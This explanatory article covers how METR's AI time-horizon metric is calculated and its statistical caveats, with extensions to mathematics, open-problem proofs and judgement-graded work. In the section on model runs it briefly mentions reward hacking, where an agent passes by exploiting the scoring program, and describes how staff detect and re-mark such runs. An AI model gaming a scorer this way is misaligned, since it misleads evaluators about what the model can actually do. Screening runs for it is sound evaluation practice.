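# Measuring AI capability by human completion time in work without checkable answers

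## What is a time horizon and how is it calculated?

A time horizon measures the capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by human completion time, which is how long a person with the relevant skill needs to finish a task to the required standard. A system's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in a paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

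Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly, which means little outside the benchmark. The time horizon is expressed in human time, a unit people already understand. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it as an application of item-response theory, which uses the same set of answers to estimate both the ability of examinees and the difficulty of questions. They say METR's key idea was to tie that difficulty scale to human time, which comes from outside the test. They contrast the time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score but has no such outside unit.

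METR built the measure on software tasks that a program can score. Much professional work, such as writing a clinical note or a legal draft, cannot be scored this way. Whether a time horizon can describe such work depends on what each step of the calculation requires.

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is. People often mistake them for the length of time an AI system can work alone, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts its estimates, rejects that reading. AI agents (models running in software that lets them use tools over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

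### Tasks, human times and model runs

The procedure starts with a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 suite, contains 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are very short software actions, 157 come from the HCAST collection, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where the aim is to optimise a result. METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The shortest tasks take about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

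Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the solution and a scoring program. It must also be one coherent piece of work. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new bug that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

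METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally receive the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the attempts that the scoring program marks as failures and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task's human completion time is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not obtain valid times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

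These people start without the context that an established worker has about a client, patient, case or codebase. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

The AI model attempts every task too, usually six to eight times, and the scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR's staff look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Software and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the marks.

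### The success curve

Every task now has a human completion time, t, and every model has a success rate on it. METR relates the two with a success curve, the fitted line that gives the probability of success for each human completion time:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here S(t) is the probability that the model completes a task of length t. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which S(t) is one half. The parameter b is the slope. The odds of success, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^b, so each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by 2^b. S(t) is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. The logarithm turns equal ratios into equal steps, which suits tasks that range from a second to more than a day.

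METR fits each model separately, choosing the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, 79 families in all, and a large family could dominate the fit. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen has four times the total weight of a lone task. To obtain a confidence interval, METR randomly resamples families, tasks and attempts many times, refits the curve each time and records how much the estimate varies.

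Solving S(t) = p gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b).

A small example with invented data shows how much depends on b. Two systems each attempt 100 runs at three task lengths.

| | Passes at 15 minutes | Passes at 1 hour | Passes at 4 hours | b | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
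| System A | 94 | 50 | 6 | 2 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| System B | 67 | 50 | 33 | 0.5 | 1 hour | 3 minutes 45 seconds |

Both systems pass half their runs at one hour, so h is 60 minutes for each. For a 15-minute task, t/h = 1/4. System A's odds of passing it are about 16 to 1, so (1/4)^b = 1/16 and b = 2. System B's odds are only 2 to 1, so b = 0.5. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. System A's odds quadruple each time the task length halves, so it reaches 80% at 30 minutes. System B's odds grow by a factor of only about 1.4 with each halving, so it needs four halvings and reaches 80% at 3.75 minutes. The two systems have the same 50% horizon, but system A's 80% horizon is eight times as long as system B's.

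Real curves look more like system B's. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of somewhat more than one hour, which gives a b of about 0.6 by the formula above.

A 50% horizon also averages over tasks on which a model's success rates differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of system-task pairs, all the runs had the same outcome, whereas they would expect about 60% if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Human completion time therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task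 hard for a particular model.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the time horizon of the best models to double. METR estimates it by plotting each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitting a straight line. If the line rises from one hour to eight hours over a year, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months. Each model's horizon is estimated without using release dates, and the method does not force the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the analysis, do not dispute the exponential growth.

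In the original 2025 paper, time horizons doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Growth has since been faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's later estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

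Lee also points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5's time horizon was three hours six months earlier, so the lower bound would mean a doubling time of about eight months, and the upper bound would mean about six weeks. The interval is wide because a fit needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

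METR responded to this ceiling on 20 November 2026 by publishing new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the earlier suite, and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. The article gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months and reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

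Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated the time horizon of the most powerful models available in November 2026 at 30 to 40 hours. He extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's internal index of model capability rather than measuring it on timed tasks. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites his estimate but disputes that it describes real research work. The essay reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier that year.

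### How modelling choices move the estimates

When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. Until 3 March 2026, METR mistakenly penalized steep slopes in its fit, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

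The logistic shape has a similar effect. It implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. Each of these failures counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve ends up shallow. METR demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave all models the same slope.

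The choice of tasks matters more. Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high scores on the few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the result. It considers task selection the main source of uncertainty, often shifting the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

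Human times are noisy as well. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high on the whole, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this raises the measured horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for this suggested a reduction of about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The problem is likely to grow with longer tasks, which are harder to time and so depend more on estimates.

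Doubling times are much less sensitive to errors in human completion times than horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning its stronger engineers to the harder tasks, which cannot be tested with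 the public data.

### What a doubling means between 2 and 30 minutes

In its formula, METR also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible curve that can only rise or stay level, and fitted it to the data. One version of their analysis also allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty.

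Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. To compare their curves with the standard one, the authors fitted each curve on some of the task families and scored its predictions on the rest, using twelve measures of accuracy. Their curves did better on all twelve, and much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of those systems, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

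So a doubling of the time horizon represents more progress at some task lengths than at others. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are about equally hard for an AI system, so it needs only a small improvement to make the almost four doublings between them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Most of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls in the range where difficulty barely changes with task length. The doublings since then are better evidence of progress because they came at lengths where longer tasks are harder.

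The finding weakens the overall trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability on the suite directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, those abilities almost coincided with METR's published horizons, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's line therefore seems to be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, but the conversion into human minutes is doubtful between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian add that the straight line may not continue for longer tasks, where new flat or steep stretches may appear. That caution applies to the longer tasks in the November update, and to any new field where nobody has yet plotted difficulty against human time.

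### Checkable answers

Every task in Time Horizon 1.1 has a checkable answer, a result that a program can mark right or wrong, such as a number, a formal proof or code checked by a test suite. These marks determine which model runs count as successes and which human attempts enter the average that gives the task its length. Automatic marking also takes little effort, which matters because METR needs around a thousand runs to evaluate one model.

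No such program exists for some work, but experts who looked at the result would agree on whether it was right. For example, two doctors who had heard the same consultation would presumably agree on whether a note of it recorded the patient's penicillin allergy. A time horizon can still be calculated for this kind of work in principle. People have to mark the results instead, which is much more expensive, but passes and failures mean the same as before.

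For other work, experts disagree. Two lawyers may differ over whether a draft letter is too aggressive without either being mistaken. Lee lists this as one way ordinary jobs differ from benchmark tasks, along with unclear assignments and goals that change midway. The formula still returns a value for h, but that value depends on who did the marking. If a stricter panel halves the odds of a pass at every task length, the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/b). For system A in the example above, it falls from 60 minutes to about 42, and for system B, which has a shallow curve, it falls from 60 minutes to 15. The stricter panel would also reject some of the human attempts, and if those were the quick ones, the recorded task lengths would rise too.

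## How has task length grown in mathematics?

Time horizons can naturally be extended from software to mathematics, because a program can mark many mathematical answers. By mid-2025, the best models had 50% time horizons of roughly one to three hours on competition problems, and the horizon on one set of these problems was doubling about every three months. AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for decades. These proofs are a much greater achievement than solving competition problems, but they can't be plotted on the same chart because nobody knows how long they would take a person.

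### Estimating horizons from published scores

The competition figures come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025. METR picked nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It inferred the horizons from those scores rather than running the models again.

Some benchmarks have results for each question, or separate results for easy, medium and hard questions. METR could fit a success curve to these much as it does for software. Other benchmarks have only one overall percentage per model, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon at which the curve predicts the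 model's actual score.

Suppose every question in a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes and a model answers 80% correctly, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. With the assumed slope, the odds fall to even at about 50 minutes, which is the model's horizon. But if each doubling of length actually multiplied the odds of failure by four, the horizon would be only 20 minutes. METR found this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems where success falls steeply with length, and the shortcut made horizons appear to grow faster than they did. The shortcut worked better on METR's own software tasks, usually coming within 25% of the full method and always within a factor of two.

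METR also had to allow for guessing, since a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction adds the chance of a lucky guess, c, to the success curve S(t):

P(t) = c + (1 − c) × S(t)

With four options, the guessing rate c is 1/4, so a model should score 62.5% on questions as long as its horizon. A raw score of 50% means the questions are longer than its horizon. METR set c to zero for questions with free-form answers.

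The last adjustment accounts for people who fail. METR mostly leaves failed attempts out of its software times, but for some of the other benchmarks, including the mathematical ones, it divided the human time by the proportion of people who succeed. If a problem takes ten minutes and half of those who try it succeed, its adjusted length is 20 minutes. This is the expected total time if one person after another tried the problem until somebody solved it. METR notes that this difference in method may make its software horizons look short compared with the others.

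### Competition problems

Two of the benchmarks, MATH and Mock AIME, consist of competition mathematics. MATH has problems at five levels of difficulty. Mock AIME imitates the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour paper of 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

The human times for MATH and the AIME are rough. For MATH, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 problems without a calculator and got 24 right. For the AIME, Kwa, who had taken the exam four times, estimated how a candidate should divide up the three hours, and METR did not time anyone. The estimate assumes that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives a range of about 5 to 24 minutes per question.

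He then adjusted for failed attempts by dividing each time by the estimated success rate of a candidate who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, which would place them among the top 250 or so in the United States. Such a candidate has a 98% chance on the first question and a 10% chance on the last, so the adjustment hardly changes the first question's time but raises the last one's from 24 minutes to about four hours. Most of the length of the hardest AIME problems therefore comes from their low success rates. METR acknowledges that the lengths would be shorter if it had used the top scorers as its reference, and says it chose this level of ability to be roughly consistent with the people in its software study.

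With these human times, mathematics falls into the same group as software and science questions. METR reported one range of horizons for the whole group and more specific figures for some of its members:

| Benchmark | Tasks | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | In the range of 50 to 200+ minutes | About 3 months |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | In the same range | 2 to 6 months |
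| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions for experts | In the same range | 2 to 6 months |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | In the same range | 2 to 6 months |
| METR's software tasks | Software and research engineering | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| OSWorld and WebArena | Operating a desktop computer or websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to the rest |

The AIME's doubling time of three months is slightly shorter than the four months for software over the same recent period, and much shorter than the 196 days METR gives for its whole software series since 2019. The difference between three and four months is too small to mean much. METR describes the result for any single benchmark as fairly noisy, and when it repeated the AIME estimate with scores from other sources, growth looked even faster, probably because those sources lacked models from early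 2024. Several benchmarks with different kinds of questions, and human times from different sources, all had doubling times of a few months, and this shared pattern is more reliable than any single benchmark's result.

The AIME could not have measured this growth for much longer. A horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every three months passes four hours, the adjusted length of the exam's hardest question, in about four months. METR listed FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, among the benchmarks it wanted to study next because it leaves more room for improvement.

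### Computer use, driving and video

Models were much worse at operating a computer. In OSWorld they use a desktop from images of the screen, and in WebArena they use websites through the underlying structure of the page. When the software horizon was about 100 minutes, the horizons on these two benchmarks were a minute or two. Both were growing at a similar rate to the software horizon, which put them about two years behind it.

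Inaccurate mouse clicks may account for part of the gap. The OSWorld paper found them in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined, though METR notes that they might not explain the poor results on WebArena. The two kinds of computer work had similar doubling times, but their horizons differed by a factor of 40 or more. A two-hour horizon in mathematics therefore gives little indication of the horizon in another field, even if both are growing at the same rate.

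The rate of growth can also differ. For Tesla's driver-assistance system, METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (a point where the driver takes over from the system) as success on a one-hour task. The time horizon measured this way doubled only about every 20 months. METR used Tesla because Waymo, which is probably far ahead in autonomous driving, does not publish the necessary data. The figure may therefore reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving cars in general.

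Video questions did not produce a usable horizon. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about video clips, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the longest videos last an hour.

METR considered whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length. CG-Bench, another video benchmark, records how much of each video a viewer needs to answer the question. In one of the few new runs in the study, METR gave the benchmark's 3,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question does not grow with the length of the video.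 A person can also skip through an hour of video to find the right moment, so running time is a poor estimate of human completion time.

### When a horizon means something

Longer tasks may be harder for AI because they have more steps, all of which must go right. A model that completes each step 99% of the time would finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. This calculation may be meaningless for tasks without this structure.

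METR therefore tested how much the odds of failure rise when the length of a task doubles. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the odds rose by a factor of less than 1.28 for more than half the models. When the odds rise this slowly, a small difference in score greatly changes the horizon. At a factor of 1.28, a model that scores 80% on ten-minute tasks has a horizon of nearly eight hours, while a model that scores 75% has a horizon of three and a half hours. In a small benchmark, that difference of five percentage points could easily be chance.

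Mock AIME did well on this test because length predicted success about equally strongly for weak and strong models. On GPQA Diamond, length predicted success well for the older GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions correctly whatever their length. When a model has almost solved a benchmark, its remaining failures may have little to do with length. METR suggested that errors in the answer key might be one cause, and it omitted models from the chart if the relationship was too weak for them. A benchmark therefore needs both a clear relationship between length and success and tasks long enough for the best models to fail.

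Task length must also reflect how long people work. METR tried price as a substitute on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, and found no significant correlation between a job's pay and the success rate of OpenAI's o1. In professional work, the fee or the number of pages is often much easier to find than the time spent, but neither can replace human completion time until someone shows that it predicts success.

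METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it used few benchmarks with short horizons, and nearly all its evidence came from tasks that are easy to run and score. It expected real work in the same fields to be harder than the benchmarks. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these benchmarks do not test.

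### Proofs of open problems

By late 2026, AI's most prominent mathematical results were proofs of open problems. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, OpenAI posted hundreds of solutions to unsolved problems in October, and confirming them could take some time. In November, a result appeared that other mathematicians could check almost immediately.

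On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

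Lean cannot tell whether the theorem in the file is really the famous problem. Someone could prove a different statement with the same name, or slip in an extra assumption. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, volunteers described four checks:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
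- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.
- Several proof checkers, including Lean's official kernel, accepted the proof.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Other mathematicians ran their own checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides logs from a run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate run at the University of Waterloo. In both runs, the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checks also covered a broader theorem that Alpöge included, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Sutherland specifies applies only to a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

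Mathematicians can thus be very confident that the proof is correct but do not yet understand it, as James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of several AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proved none of them outright.

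Two claimed proofs of another open problem were less well established. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that certain calculations with polynomials cannot be done efficiently, a statement written as VP ≠ VNP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a 70-page paper by an internal Claude model, with a version in Lean. Anthropic stated in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." It also warned that the Lean check does not establish that the formal statements capture everything the paper claims. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reported that OpenAI published a different proof about six hours later, also with a Lean version, and that both proofs still needed independent analysis by experts.

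### Why open problems have no human completion time

No one has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so there are no successful human times to average. The adjustment for failure does not help either, because it divides the time by the proportion of people who succeed, and the length of a problem grows without limit as that proportion approaches zero.

A problem's age is no substitute for the time a person would need to solve it. The Riemann hypothesis stood for 167 years and Valiant's conjecture for 47, but that does not mean the first task was three and a half times as long as the second. Age depends on when someone posed the problem, not on how many people tried to solve it or how hard they tried. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many experts spent little time working directly on the hypothesis because they saw no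 clear path to a solution. Even a complete record of their hours would give only a lower limit on the time a person would need.

Proof length is just as misleading. On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed all his checks. Measured in lines of code, the task would have become more than 200 times shorter in less than a week, even though the theorems had not changed.

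Engadget reported that Alpöge's work with Claude took six weeks. Alpöge chose the general approach, and he says Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Because the six weeks cover their joint work, we can't infer from them how long Alpöge would have needed alone or what Claude could have done without him.

Experts could estimate how long an open problem would take, as they already do for some software tasks. Researchers can check the software estimates against how long people took to complete similar work, but mathematicians have few comparable cases for a problem that no one has managed to solve. An estimate made after the solution appears is likely to be too low, because the right approach then looks obvious.

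Even with good estimates of human completion time, calculating a horizon requires a success rate, and announcements of proofs leave out the failures. A system that solved 300 open problems would have a success rate of 75% if it had tried 400, but only 1% if it had tried 30,000.

### Final answers, formal proofs and informal proofs

METR measured growth in mathematics only on problems with a final answer. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one without checking the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right answer by a faulty argument still gets full marks. The doubling time of about three months describes progress at finding such answers, on problems with adjusted lengths of up to about four hours.

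Lean can check every step of a formal proof of any length, so a time horizon for such proofs is possible in principle, especially for formalisation, the work of turning a known proof into code. Researchers could time people formalising smaller theorems and record how often models succeed at the same work. According to NDTV, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had formalised the very large proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. However, the 11 days are the model's running time, and a time horizon would need the time a skilled person takes.

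Informal proofs, the ordinary written arguments in mathematical papers, need a referee. Claude (2026), an August 2026 paper on the Riemann zeta function, lists the AI model as its author. Two mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, independently re-derived the argument and took responsibility for communicating it, and a colleague oversaw a Lean version. The Clay Mathematics Institute also relies on human judgement in awarding its million-dollar prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to International Business Times, its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. METR's study did not include informal proofs, which are the part of mathematics most like clinical notes or legal drafts because a qualified reader has to decide whether the work is good enough.

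Unlike other professions, mathematicians can have their work checked without a referee. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how he uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean, and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. This turns an informal proof into a formal one that a program can check. The method works because mathematical terms have exact definitions that a computer can use, whereas there is no comparable definition of, for example, a good letter to an opposing lawyer.

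## How long does a person need for a task with no fixed end point?

A programmer attempting one of METR's tasks can stop when the scoring program accepts the solution, but a lawyer writing a memo gets no such signal. The memo may be good enough after an hour, and another day of checking and redrafting would probably still improve it. Its human completion time therefore depends on the quality required, and a time horizon for this kind of work has no definite meaning until someone specifies that quality.

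### One memo at three standards

Suppose a company wants to know whether it can end an office lease early. Its lawyers could write rough notes for a colleague, a draft for a senior lawyer to correct, or finished advice for the client. Suppose also that an AI model writes many memos of this kind and experts mark them against all three standards.

For simplicity, we assume the success curve has slope b = 1, so doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The 50% horizon is then h = t × S/(1 − S), where t is the human completion time and S is the share of memos that pass.

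| Standard | Human completion time | Memos that pass | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes for a colleague | 1 hour | 80% | 4 hours |
| Draft for a senior lawyer to correct | 3 hours | 50% | 3 hours |
| Finished advice for the client | 10 hours | 10% | 1 hour 7 minutes |

The same model has a horizon of four hours for drafts and just over one hour for finished advice. The horizon would stay at four hours only if extra quality made the memo harder for the model by exactly as much as extra length normally does, in which case the pass rates would be 57% for drafts and 29% for finished advice. This model does worse than that because it is better at outlining a memo than at perfecting one. A model that was unusually good at checking legal authorities might have a longer horizon for finished advice than for drafts.

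Errors are much larger when the times and the marks are based on different standards. Researchers might use the ten hours a law firm takes to produce finished work, but ask graders only whether a colleague would find the memo useful. The model would then pass 80% of the time on a task listed as ten hours long, which gives a horizon of 40 hours. The opposite mistake, timing rough notes but marking them as finished advice, gives a horizon of about 7 minutes.

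In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had finance professionals build ten spreadsheet models of the kind banks use to value companies and plan takeovers. Each took an average of 18.3 hours, and expert graders gave them an average score of 77.2% on a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. So 18.3 hours is the time needed for work of roughly that quality, and a perfect spreadsheet would presumably take longer.

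OpenAI's GPT-5.4 outscored the human expert on three of the ten tasks. The graders judged that eight of its ten spreadsheets were worth correcting and that the other two would need rebuilding from scratch. Its success rate is therefore 30% if it has to beat the expert and 80% if it only has to produce something worth correcting. With b = 1, its horizon would be about nine times as long under the second standard as under the first.

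METR dealt with a similar problem in RE-Bench, whose tasks have no natural end point. People had eight hours to get the best score they could (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). METR set the length of each task at eight hours and used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark. Researchers could do the same with memos by giving lawyers four hours each and having experts grade the results. The human time would then be known exactly, so all the uncertainty would be in the grading.

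Marking rules affect the measured time horizon even on METR's own tasks. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of requiring models to reach the human standard, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from under an hour to nearly two hours. They think this overstates what the model can do, because getting half marks is easier than reaching the human standard half the time.

### Timed trials

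Timing people is the most direct way to find human completion times, but the results depend on the trial's rules. METR paid bonuses for completing tasks and for finishing faster than other participants. Rewarding speed is reasonable when a program enforces the standard for completed work. In a memo-writing trial, a speed bonus would encourage people to hand in worse memos, so researchers would have to grade the human work as carefully as the AI's. For the ten tasks in *FrontierFinance*, experts spent over 180 hours building spreadsheets, and grading took over 50 hours more.

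Trials also tend to miss slow attempts. METR based its recorded times for longer tasks on only the 286 of 558 human attempts that succeeded. The payment scheme encouraged people to give up when they were stuck, and most attempts ended within eight hours. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes two hypothetical tasks, one that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes anywhere from 1 to 100. Both would have about the same recorded time, because the successful attempts would all be shorter than eight hours.

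METR left out failures because many had causes that do not apply to AI, such as boredom or a lack of specialist knowledge. Kwa and colleagues also fitted a success curve to the human attempts. It gave people a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme.

Overhead also inflates completion times for the shortest tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might contain as little as two and a half minutes of work on the task itself. This overhead may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

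In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR acknowledged that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise horizons by about 25%. METR puts more weight on consistency than on any particular convention. Consistency is harder across professions, where one researcher might time a first draft and another the final version.

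### Expert estimates

Asking an expert how long a task should take is much cheaper than timing it. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, even at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. Two studies show how far such estimates can be from measured times:

| Work | Estimated time | Measured time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes rated under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
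| Software fixes rated 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours 12 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| APEX-Agents, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks | 1.8 hours | 1.4 hours | Krumdick and colleagues |
| *FrontierFinance* spreadsheets | 12.5 hours | 18.3 hours | Krumdick and colleagues |

The software fixes come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in public code. METR timed only four of the shorter fixes and two of the longer ones, so the figures are rough. Part of the gap also comes from a difference in familiarity with the code, since the estimates were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with it.

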